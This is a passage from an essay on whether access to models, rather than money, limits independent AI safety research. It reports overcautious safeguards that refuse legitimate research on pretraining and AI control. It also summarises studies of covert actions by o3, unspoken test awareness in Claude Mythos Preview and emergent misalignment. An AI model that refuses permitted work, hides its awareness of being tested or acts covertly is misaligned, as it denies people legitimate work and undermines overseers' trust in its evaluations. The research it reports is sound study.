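| AL2 | Also token probabilities, unfiltered fine-tuning, responses of the safety filters | Also tool settings and a detailed account of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
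| AL3 | Also full activations, custom training methods, full access to the safety filters | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The match to the Code is their own interpretation. They consider AL1 the minimum, but outsiders had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most a quarter of the time AL1 requires. They think companies could offer AL2 now. When they wrote, in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

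Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes the simpler rule that outsiders should get whatever access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from this rule. The rule is still sensible, because an outsider who cannot repeat a company's test has to take its result on trust.

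### METR's work with four developers

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The assessment covered four weeks.

Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports for approval. This time the companies saw a draft a week before publication but could not veto the public report. They could remove or anonymise their own private information, and METR noted these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

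Any company could also withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its judgment. It held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

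The access also required work from METR. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on structuring and negotiating the agreements. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's output, and runs background checks on new staff. A small university group might struggle to meet the same standard.

### Anthropic's usage-data pilot

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR studied how people use Claude. Each group wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received only grouped results, never the conversations. Anthropic has since published these results for anyone to use.

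Anthropic could review the work for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information and information that would help people break its rules. Otherwise the groups could publish what they liked, even if it was inconvenient for the company. OpenAI's standard terms allow less freedom. Excerpts from its contracts with outside testers show that testers need written approval before publishing and must treat the output of unreleased models as confidential.

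The groups had less freedom over how they did the research. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not do this on real Claude conversations because a privacy review after every attempt would have made their studies impractical. They practised instead on a public set of conversations that contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic removed or edited 2 to 3% of the result categories for each group, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because the wording had probably produced misleading results.

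According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company chose groups for its pilot that it already knew and trusted and that had expertise it lacked. It paid for the computing, and its staff checked every category by hand before sharing it. Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive, and had not decided whether it could run one on a larger scale.

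### Why the pricing rules fail

None of these permissions has a list price. The closest substitute is the price of tokens from the company's public models. At $10 per million, 100 million tokens from an unreleased model would add $1,000 to the total, the same as 100 million tokens from a public one, and the permission itself would add nothing. The access that the Code requires after release is free, but it is still worth something to an evaluator.

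Sometimes the developer pays the assessor. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money or API credits, although some decline. When an assessor accepts, OpenAI is buying a test as well as granting access, so it is not obvious which side is the donor.

The donor's cost is hard to use because most of it has little to do with computing. In summer 2026 Google took part in what Google DeepMind (2026) calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a sealed part of a computer, where Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the weights. Google had described the model as the cheapest in its family. According to the technical report, the extra computing was under 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements, and the main expense was legal agreements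 and code review.

Suppose a company's lawyers, engineers and security staff spend a total of six working weeks on a similar arrangement. At $300,000 per person per year, that costs about $35,000. If the evaluator then uses 200 million tokens, the computing costs at most $2,000 at list price. If access were valued at what it costs the company to provide, a company with slow lawyers would appear to contribute more than one with an efficient process, and a company's contribution would appear to fall as it got better at granting access.

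The company also accepts some risk of a leak. If a leak would cost it $1 billion and the arrangement raises the chance of one by 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is $10,000. At 1 in 1,000 it is $1 million. Nobody can estimate such a small probability well enough to choose between these figures.

Cash-equivalent value works no better. An organisation that exists to test unreleased models might refuse any realistic sum in place of access to them, while a laboratory that studies open-weight models might accept $100 instead. METR would not take the money, and neither would AVERI, which refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts API credits from six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the value of an evaluation also goes to governments and the public, and the sum an evaluator would accept does not include their share.

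A market price for this kind of access is unlikely to emerge. Companies grant access to particular people for a particular purpose and can often withdraw it, so a researcher who no longer needs it cannot sell it.

### The argument for a separate line

Donors who use a resource total to judge what another dollar would achieve need to know whether money can buy what the field lacks. Companies rarely sell deep model access, so another million dollars usually cannot buy more of it this year. Including a dollar value for access in the total makes access look interchangeable with cash.

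Suppose each test of an unreleased model needs $100,000 for staff and one permission from the developer, and someone values each permission at $100,000 as well. The table compares two imaginary fields.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Permissions | 5 | 10 |
| Dollar total | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Tests it can run | 5 | 5 |
| Tests after a donor adds $500,000 | 5 | 10 |

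The two fields have the same total and run the same number of tests, but the donor's money doubles field B's output and does nothing for field A's. A cash-only total would show that A has more money, but not why A cannot use it. The donor needs to know both how much cash and how many permissions each field has.

In practice, a group without access to an unreleased model can often study a public or open-weight one instead and learn part of what it wanted to know. A total that combines model access with other resources is less misleading when these substitutes are better.

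One objection is that money can buy access indirectly. METR needed lawyers and good security to work with the four developers, and a donor can pay for both. Donors can also fund the software that makes access safer. Google's pilot used PySyft, which took nearly a decade and more than 400 contributors to develop, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined thanks a philanthropic funder as well as Google's staff.

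Campaigning for new laws may help too. AVERI endorsed a bill that Illinois adopted in July 2026. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits starting in 2028. These audits will check whether companies comply with the law, so they may do little for researchers who want to study something else.

This objection is right about the long run, but a donor who pays for software or a campaign cannot know how much access will result, because the company or the legislature makes the final decision. The cash total also already includes this spending, so giving the resulting access a dollar value would count part of it twice.

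Another objection is that access counted on a separate line can't be compared with dollars. This is a real drawback for a donor choosing between a research grant and a campaign for better access, but comparing the research each would make possible is better than inventing a price. For example, one more permission might allow one more test in field A, where another $100,000 would allow none. In field B, the money might allow the test and the permission add nothing, so no single dollar value for a permission could be right in both fields.

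Some access also goes on sale within months. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, after which any customer could pay for the model's answers. Early access to those answers was worth only the head start, although a few months can matter a great deal to researchers who use the newest models as tools. But a release does not normally put a model's helpful-only version or its activations on sale. An entry for early access should therefore end on the release date, while an entry for deeper access should continue as long as the permission lasts.

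### What the line would record

An access line would need five pieces of information:

- Who has access, including whether they applied or the company invited them.
- Which model or data they can use, and whether the model is on sale.
- What they can see and change, listed item by item. Charnock and colleagues' levels are a useful summary, but "black-box" would not tell a reader whether an evaluator had the helpful-only version.
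- How long the access lasts, in business days, and how much of that time falls before release.
- Whether they can publish, including who can approve, delay or edit the results.

The table fills in these details for the three cases above.

| | METR's risk report | Usage-data pilot | Double-blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | METR | Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, all known to Anthropic | AVERI, and separately Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
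| Model or data | Best internal models of four developers | About 250,000 Claude conversations per group | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on sale |
| Depth | Answers, raw reasoning, private company information | Grouped results only | Answers only, with the questions hidden from Google |
| Time | Four-week assessment | One main run each, then about 60 days for analysis | Part of July and August 2026 |
| Publication | No veto, but companies could redact or withdraw | Free, after review on four points | Method published, but no score |

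Adding these entries together would be a mistake, because ten evaluators who each have access to a model's outputs for a week cannot do the work of one who has access to its activations for two months. A summary could instead give the number of arrangements at each access level and their typical length.

Part of this record already exists. The Code requires signatories to report to the EU's AI Office on the access they gave evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers' external testing with the Code's requirements. Evaluators could fill some of the gaps themselves, but often only after a model's release. METR warns its staff that even saying they don't have access to a model can reveal which models they do have access to.

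The example grant would have no entry on the access line, because the laboratory can use only models that anyone can buy. If the company also let the laboratory study a helpful-only version for twelve months, the access line would gain an entry, but the dollar value of the credits would stay the same under the list-price rule.

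## Does access, not money, limit research that studies models?

A separate line for access would be useful even if researchers only occasionally lacked it. A stronger claim is that access limits empirical safety research more than money does. Bucknall and Trager (2023) come close to saying this in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, where they call insufficient access "a substantial bottleneck for external researchers". If the claim is true of most research on models, giving more cash to this part of the field will achieve little.

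### Binding constraints and shadow prices

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently holds output down. Field A in the previous section had $1 million and five permissions to test unreleased models, and each test needed $100,000 and one permission:

- Number of tests = cash ÷ $100,000, or the number of permissions, whichever is smaller

The money would pay for ten tests but the field can run only five, so permissions are the binding constraint.

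The shadow price of an input is the extra output gained from one more unit of it, whether or not it has a market price. In field A, one more permission would allow a sixth test, but another $100,000 would allow no more tests, so the shadow price of a permission is one test and that of money is zero. If developers granted 20 permissions, the field would run out of money after ten tests. The shadow price of a permission would then be zero, and that of $100,000 would be one test.

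Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this idea to AI companies. If better models and compute for experiments are strong complements, a shortage of compute can slow research no matter how good the models become.

Most safety projects have more freedom than field A. A team without a permission can spend its $100,000 studying an open-weight model instead. Suppose that study is worth s as much as a test of the closed model, where s lies between 0 and 1. Field A can then run five full tests and five substitutes:

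- Output = 5 + 5s

One more permission adds 1 − s by turning a substitute into a full test, while another $100,000 adds s by paying for one more substitute.

| Value of a substitute study (s) | One more permission adds | Another $100,000 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 test | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Even in a field that is short of permissions to use restricted models, money adds more than access if a test on a substitute model is worth more than half as much as a test on the restricted one. Whether access is the main limit therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from models they can already use.

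### The argument in steps

1. Some important questions about AI safety need access that companies do not sell.
2. Open-weight models and public APIs are poor substitutes for that access, so s is low.
3. The people who would study these questions can get the money they need.
4. More access would therefore produce more research than more money.

The conclusion follows only if the first three statements are true of the same projects. A rich evaluator that already has access could be evidence for one statement, and a poor university laboratory that lacks access could be evidence for another, but the argument would apply to neither.

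### What researchers reported in 2023

Bucknall and Trager interviewed twelve AI researchers. Seven of them, all academics, said that access largely determines which projects they pursue. One described entire projects that a laboratory might have done if it had not "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations".

Eight of the twelve wanted more information about the models. They found it hard to explain a model's behaviour without knowing how the company had trained it. Bucknall and Trager give the example of a writer called janus, who explained some odd behaviour by assuming that the developer had trained the model on human feedback. After publishing, janus learned from several credible sources that it had not. The developer could have prevented this mistake by disclosing how it trained the model, which would have required no compute.

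Some interviews point to a shortage of money instead. One researcher who needed to fine-tune a model could not use an open one because the largest were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. A doctoral student said API experiments get expensive without credits, especially when they need enough answers for statistically significant results. Several interviewees thought researchers could still do plenty of useful evaluation just by reading a model's answers.

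Bucknall and Trager also examined 66 safety papers and recorded how the researchers had got access to the models they studied.

| Research area | Papers | Model built in-house | Open model | API | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers at private firms wrote 37 of the papers and used in-house models in 26 of them. Academics wrote 18 and used an in-house model in one.

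This pattern fits the claim that access shapes research, but it is weak evidence for it. The search began with papers from five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it was bound to find many in-house models. It also missed the projects that academics gave up, because they never became papers.

The interviews are more direct evidence, but parts of them are out of date. One researcher complained that the open models of the time struggled to follow instructions to let x and y stand for particular words, which GPT-4 did easily. Researchers can now download far larger models, including one with 671 billion parameters (weights).

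Other changes have made access more valuable. In 2023 an interviewee thought no interpretability technique was mature enough to use on the largest models, so permission to study their internals would have achieved little. Anthropic has since used such techniques on Claude Mythos Preview. The shadow price of that permission rises as the techniques improve.

### Experiments that needed access nobody sells

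Apollo Research argued for deeper access in May 2026. Its argument is mostly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, researchers can learn little from its test results about how it will behave with customers.

In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions (things the model does and conceals) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both results suggest that o3 takes fewer covert actions when it reasons about being tested. The starting rates differ, presumably because the two experiments used different cases. In the first experiment, the ordinary test detected only a little over half as many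 covert actions as the test with that reasoning removed.

Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested but didn't say so. In automated audits, other AI models led Mythos Preview through simulated situations, and a tool translated its activations into short descriptions just before each reply. In one audit, Mythos Preview played a consumer assistant that answered cooking questions and had to secretly promote sponsors' products. Its replies never mentioned a test, but the tool described its internal state as "Evaluating an assistant’s authenticity".

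Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, after removing conversations that openly mentioned testing. According to Apollo, 6.5% of turns showed unspoken awareness and 0.8% showed spoken awareness, so someone reading only the text would have missed most of it. About 29% of conversations contained some unspoken awareness.

The 6.5% is uncertain, partly because another 9.4% of turns were too ambiguous to classify. Anthropic also tried a simpler detector, which compared the model's activations with those it produced when told it was in a test, and the two tools' results agreed only weakly. But when Anthropic's staff used the model for real coding work, the first tool found unspoken awareness in only about 0.3% of turns, so it was not flagging turns indiscriminately.

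Anthropic then suppressed the activations linked to test awareness, using an earlier version of the model. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model became more willing to help people misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less often than two older Claude models did normally. Unspoken awareness therefore seems to have distorted these tests less than spoken awareness did in the tests of o3. Anthropic could find this out only by changing the activations.

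| Result | What the researchers had to do |
|---|---|
| Change in o3's covert actions | Edit the model's raw reasoning and let it continue |
| Spoken test awareness in Mythos Preview | Read its raw reasoning and replies |
| Unspoken test awareness | Read its activations and translate them into words |
| Behaviour with awareness suppressed | Change its activations while it ran |

An ordinary API customer could only have checked the replies for spoken test awareness. The first premise is therefore true of at least some important questions, and those questions are likely to come up again. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, also shows significant test awareness that it does not always put into words.

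However, Anthropic's own staff did the work on Mythos Preview, so it does not show that answering the question required outside access. Outsiders could add an independent check, which would be valuable because Anthropic's two detectors often disagreed. Apollo already had the access it needed for the o3 experiment. The strongest evidence that access, not money, limits this research would be important experiments that nobody has been able to run, and these are hard to count.

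It is also unclear how often evaluators need this much access. Charnock and colleagues, who proposed the three levels described in the previous section, do not settle when a risk or a type of test requires the deeper levels.

### What researchers have found with public tools

The best-known evidence against the second premise is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Betley, Warncke and colleagues published further experiments in the journal Nature, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

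The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example recommending that AI enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate for GPT-4.1, a newer model, was about 50%. Models trained on secure code showed no similar effect.

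Any OpenAI customer could have run this experiment at the time, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning through its API. The researchers thank OpenAI for credits from its Researcher Access Program, and two of them had a grant from Open Philanthropy. A total that counted only cash would leave out the credits.

To see how the misalignment developed, the researchers switched to an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and tested copies saved every ten steps of training. They also found the effect in a version that Alibaba had not yet trained to follow instructions, so the effect does not depend on that training. The open model was better than GPT-4o for this work because OpenAI does not provide such copies.

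Public access can also disappear. OpenAI says that on May 7, 2026, it closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that had never used it. On July 2 it shut out those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model, and everyone else will lose the ability to fine-tune new models on January 6, 2027. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with all their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027.

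A laboratory with no history of fine-tuning at OpenAI therefore could not repeat the original experiment today, even with ample funding. It could try other companies. Tessl, a software firm, reported after OpenAI's announcement that large customers could still fine-tune some Google and Anthropic models through cloud platforms. Fine-tuning those would test whether the effect occurs in other companies' models, but it would not check the original result.

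Access to o3 also ends, on December 11, 2026. OpenAI sometimes sells customers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, so money may still buy back some of this access. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies keep old models available to researchers, partly so that they could reproduce each other's results.

### Do findings from open-weight models carry over?

Many safety researchers study open-weight models, hoping the results will apply to closed ones. Researchers first discovered emergent misalignment in a closed model, and later work shows that a study of open models could easily have missed it.

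In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and compared it with versions trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both runs. These were the only families tested with more than 200 billion parameters.

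A laboratory that picked three of the twelve models at random would have had a 55% chance of missing both. A laboratory that could afford only small models would have missed both. In this case the best remedy might have been money for larger experiments, since both models were free to download.

Other training data, such as bad medical advice, can produce the effect in smaller models. Betley and colleagues cite studies that found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models and finds that their susceptibility varies across almost the full range of its measure. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible.

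*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested open models by putting examples of bad advice in the prompt, without training the models. Most of them gave misaligned answers less than 3% of the time, and often never, but one version of Qwen3-32B reached 9.6% on one set of examples. Long prompts full of reckless advice often made the models refuse or produce nonsense instead. A laboratory that used any one of these models as a stand-in for a closed model could get a very misleading answer.

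Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early could prevent broad misalignment, because the open models usually learned to write insecure code first. In five of the seven training runs with emergent misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues had concluded from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that early stopping would not work. Both groups used open models, so they don't need access to closed ones to settle their disagreement.

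The researchers could not test early stopping on GPT-4o because they had no access to copies from partway through training. Instead, they made each training step much smaller, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. This was a partial substitute, since they found a useful remedy for the closed model but could not check whether their original explanation applied to it.

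For interpretability, the second premise looks stronger. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that most methods need a model's weights and activations, so outsiders can use them only on open-weight models, even though worries about closed frontier models motivate much of the work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls it uncertain whether techniques developed on smaller models will work on frontier ones. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) covers only models with up to 7 billion parameters and states that larger commercial models could not be tested because their internals were inaccessible.

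The most encouraging evidence that findings from one model carry over to others comes from *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026). In many models, a particular pattern of activations controls whether the model refuses a request, and adding that pattern can make it refuse harmless ones. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues studied 11 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters to find out whether a refusal pattern found in one model would work in another.

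They first ran the same ordinary questions through both models and fitted a formula that translated one model's activations into the other's. A refusal pattern translated this way had 54% of the effect of the second model's own pattern. When they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the questions, the figure rose to 102%. Random patterns had at most 1% of that effect. The method also worked when translating from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-70B, a model about 70 times larger.

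This suggests that researchers could do much of the work on small models, then apply it to a large one using only a few prompts. But fitting the formula requires the large model's activations, and none of the 11 models was a closed frontier model. If the result holds for closed models, a group with only a few days of access could get much more done by bringing tools it had already built elsewhere.

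Methods seem to carry over better than particular findings. Armstrong and colleagues found a refusal pattern by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Anthropic used the same kind of subtraction to find patterns related to test awareness in Mythos Preview. Someone who learns the technique on an open model can use it inside a company, even if the exact results differ.

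This evidence supports different values of s for different kinds of research. The value is high for developing a method or finding out whether a kind of failure can happen at all, provided the laboratory can afford large open models. It is close to zero for finding out whether Mythos Preview has recognised a particular test, because another model's activations can't show that.

### Rival bottlenecks

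The third premise is that researchers can get enough money. There is little direct evidence on this for safety research that depends on access, but several surveys cover what limits related work.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about computing. Talent mattered more to them than computing when they chose projects, explained a project's success or decided how to spend extra funding. They also rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of computing. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a CSET paper with more than 500 respondents, reached the same conclusion. The exception was researchers who already used a lot of computing, who wanted more.

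These surveys are now dated and covered AI researchers in general, but they are still a reason not to assume that free compute will produce more research. They do not show that money was plentiful, because hiring talented people also takes money. Most researchers CSET surveyed thought that government grants would be useful to them. Money would stop helping only if nobody suitable were left to hire.

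In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), researchers in AI safety and ethics ranked lack of time as the biggest obstacle to studies with human participants, followed by funding and then finding participants. One researcher had to give up a neuroscience study after losing a major grant. The argument's third premise does not hold for this group.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews that covered what might stop AI from doing AI research by itself. Computing came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. These counts do not reverse CSET's result, since the limits on automating research may be quite different from the limits on one person's next project.

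Funders describe another bottleneck, a shortage of people to assess grants. According to 80,000 Hours, staff at Coefficient Giving regularly report that they could give more if they had more grantmakers, and other large funders have said the same. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He says that with one fewer grantmaker, the money will usually "just sit in an account for another year".

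At $100,000 a project, $30 million would pay for 300 projects. The true number would be lower, because many grants are larger and some of the money goes to policy and training. This evidence comes from people trying to recruit grantmakers, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. But it is plausible, because funding has grown quickly and learning to judge projects takes time.

When grantmakers are scarce, an extra dollar may achieve almost nothing this year in a foundation's account but could pay for an experiment next week in a laboratory's. The third premise can therefore be true of the field as a whole, which has plenty of money, but false of a researcher who is still waiting for someone to read an application.

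An AI company's credits can be worth more to the field than an equal sum given to a foundation, because the company reviews applications itself and researchers do not have to wait for a foundation's staff. This advantage is smaller if the company is also slow.

Some groups do satisfy the third premise. METR, for example, has ample donations but cannot buy access to unreleased models. One more access permission could be worth more to such an evaluator than another $100,000, if it had enough staff to use it. If its staff were already busy with other tests, more access or money would be worth almost nothing until it hired someone.

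### Which research the argument fits

The table combines these results. The last column is a judgement about a typical project, and individual laboratories will differ.

| Kind of research | Value of public or open-weight models | Most likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether a closed model hides its awareness of a test | Low | Access to raw reasoning and activations |
| Checking a developer's own safety results | Low | The same access the developer's staff had |
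| Studying how misalignment develops during training | High, if the models are large enough | Money for computing, and skilled staff |
| Developing interpretability methods | High | Skilled staff and computing |
| Applying those methods to closed frontier models | Low | Access to activations |
| Measuring how released models answer harmful requests | High | Credits and staff time |
| Studying how people respond to AI | High | Time, funding and participants |

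The argument is convincing for the first, second and fifth rows, at least for evaluators with enough money and staff. Each of these projects examines a particular closed model, so an open one can't replace it. They are also among the projects that matter most to governments and customers, who need to know about the models that companies use and sell.

The claim that access, not money, limits research does not fit the other rows, which probably cover a large part of published safety research. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment without special access and explained much of it with open models. If companies opened their models to everyone, some of this research would improve, but many labs would still need money for compute or someone to run the experiments.

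Access and money also complement each other within a single project. A group that receives a model's activations needs money to store, analyse and protect them, so either access or money alone would achieve little.

Even where access limits research more than money does, donors should not necessarily spend their money trying to get it, because they may fail. Suppose one more permission is worth a full test and $100,000 spent on open-weight research is worth 0.3 of a test. If $100,000 spent on campaigning for access has a 10% chance of producing one permission, it is worth 0.1 of a test, so the donor should fund the research. The campaign would be the better choice if it had a 40% chance of success, or if success gave many groups access.

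The example grant could ease the main constraint on a laboratory that measures how released models answer harmful requests, but a laboratory that needs a closed model's activations could spend every credit and still be unable to run its experiment.

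## Access to the best models as research tools

A laboratory may rely on a model for its work even if it has no use for the model's activations. AI models write code, run experiments and check results, so a better model lets the same staff do more research.

Someone who studies a model needs that particular model, perhaps with its raw reasoning, and the study may still be worth doing six months after release. Someone who uses a model as an assistant doesn't need the raw reasoning, but works more slowly in every month that a better model exists and they can't use it. Rate limits also matter more for assistant use, because a team whose AI agents write code all day has to stop when it reaches the limit, while a few thousand answers can be enough to measure how a model behaves.

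### The case for equal access

Nardo (2026) argues in *Model access for third-parties* that safety groups outside the AI companies should be able to use the same models as the companies' own staff. These groups include evaluators, forecasters, grantmakers and academic laboratories, but not governments, rival AI companies or the general public. The post appeared on July 1 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

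Nardo lists five things that could put outsiders behind, starting with the one likely to matter most:

1. Non-release: the company never sells its best model, or supplies it only to partners such as the military.
2. Release delay: staff use a model for weeks or months before anyone else can.
3. Safeguards: the model refuses requests from outsiders that it would carry out for staff.
4. Cost and rate limits: outsiders can use the model, but not as heavily as staff do.
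5. Elicitation: staff can fine-tune the model for their own tasks and outsiders cannot.

Nardo expects release delays to grow as governments become more involved in release decisions and models need more vetting, though companies' need for revenue encourages earlier release. The fifth source seems less serious, because a model a company has tuned for its own coding and research should also do well on similar work elsewhere.

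Nardo expects the best models to get more expensive, but thinks outsiders could afford them if companies sold access without a markup. Philanthropists could spend billions of dollars on AI labour and protect themselves against rising prices by investing in computing. If that were not enough, outsiders could ask for subsidies, and would have a stronger case once they could show what they had achieved with the models.

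This is optimistic about both the price and the budget. "Without a markup" could mean charging the $1 of electricity in the earlier server example or the $20 that a waiting customer would have paid. A company with full machines would probably want the $20. The thirteen funders in Manifund's table expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026 for all purposes, so spending billions on AI labour alone would need much larger budgets. But if Nardo is right, this kind of work is limited by whether the companies permit it.

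Nardo's boldest claim is that equal access might be worth more than having ten times as many people in outside organisations. The claim depends on a forecast of how much AI will speed up research over the next few years.

### How a fixed delay becomes more costly

Nardo takes the forecast from the AI Futures model, which projects how many times faster AI will make software research and development. The ratios below divide the staff's speed-up by the outsiders'.

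| Date | Staff | Outsiders 3 months behind | Ratio | Outsiders 6 months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

In the first row, staff have AI that can take over coding, and by the last row they have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Nardo marks the outsiders' figures for June 2028 as uncertain.

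The outsiders' speed-ups are the staff's from three or six months earlier. Outsiders who are three months behind in May 2029 have the models that staff had in February, so their speed-up is 84. If U(T) is the speed-up from the best model at time T, and d is the delay, then:

- Ratio = U(T) ÷ U(T − d)

If the speed-up doubled every three months, a three-month delay would always leave staff twice as fast as outsiders. In the forecast, the speed-up grows at an increasing rate, rising about ninefold between November 2028 and February 2029 and then twentyfold in the next three months, so the same delay leaves outsiders further behind. Nardo expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and describes the gap as growing from 2-fold to 60-fold. The 60-fold gap is about what the last row implies for a delay of four and a half months.

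We can use the same figures to test the claim about headcount. Suppose 100 researchers work outside the companies, and output is roughly the number of people multiplied by their speed-up.

| | June 2028 | February 2029 | May 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with equal access | 280 | 8,400 | 170,000 |
| 1,000 people, 3 months behind | 2,000 | 9,000 | 84,000 |
| 1,000 people, 6 months behind | 1,500 | 3,300 | 9,000 |

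In 2028, extra people are worth far more than equal access. In February 2029 the two are worth about the same if the delay is three months, and by May equal access is clearly better. The calculation overstates the value of extra people, because a field that grew tenfold would duplicate some work and struggle to find enough good researchers.

It also favors equal access, because it assumes that AI speeds up every part of a project. Suppose a project would take 100 days without AI, including 10 days that AI cannot shorten, such as time spent waiting for volunteers or an ethics board. In February 2029 staff would finish in 11 days and outsiders in 20, a ratio of 1.8 instead of 9. In May both would need about 10 to 11 days, and the delay would hardly matter. Nardo accepts that the table probably overstates the gap, since AI will speed up much of the outsiders' work less than it does software.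 But if even a small part of the work is fixed, the gap can shrink as models improve, and ten times the headcount would then be the better choice.

All these speed-ups are forecasts for 2028 and 2029. The closest thing to a measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the question and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

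METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than with outsiders. Outsiders also have strong models, so getting the best ones a few months late probably slows their work by well under a factor of two today.

The delay seems real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could miss the acceleration, which becomes clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the graph. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. That number is a loose guess, but if it is even roughly right, budgets and rate limits hold outsiders back more than release dates do.

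### What other researchers replied

Nardo had not seen safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work, but several did so in the replies. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for research on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it cannot be trusted. Another found Claude Fable 5 unusable for some research because it blocked anything involving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, even for toy models. A strategy researcher at Forethought, a research nonprofit, was blocked fairly often over about five days, mostly while reviewing documents.

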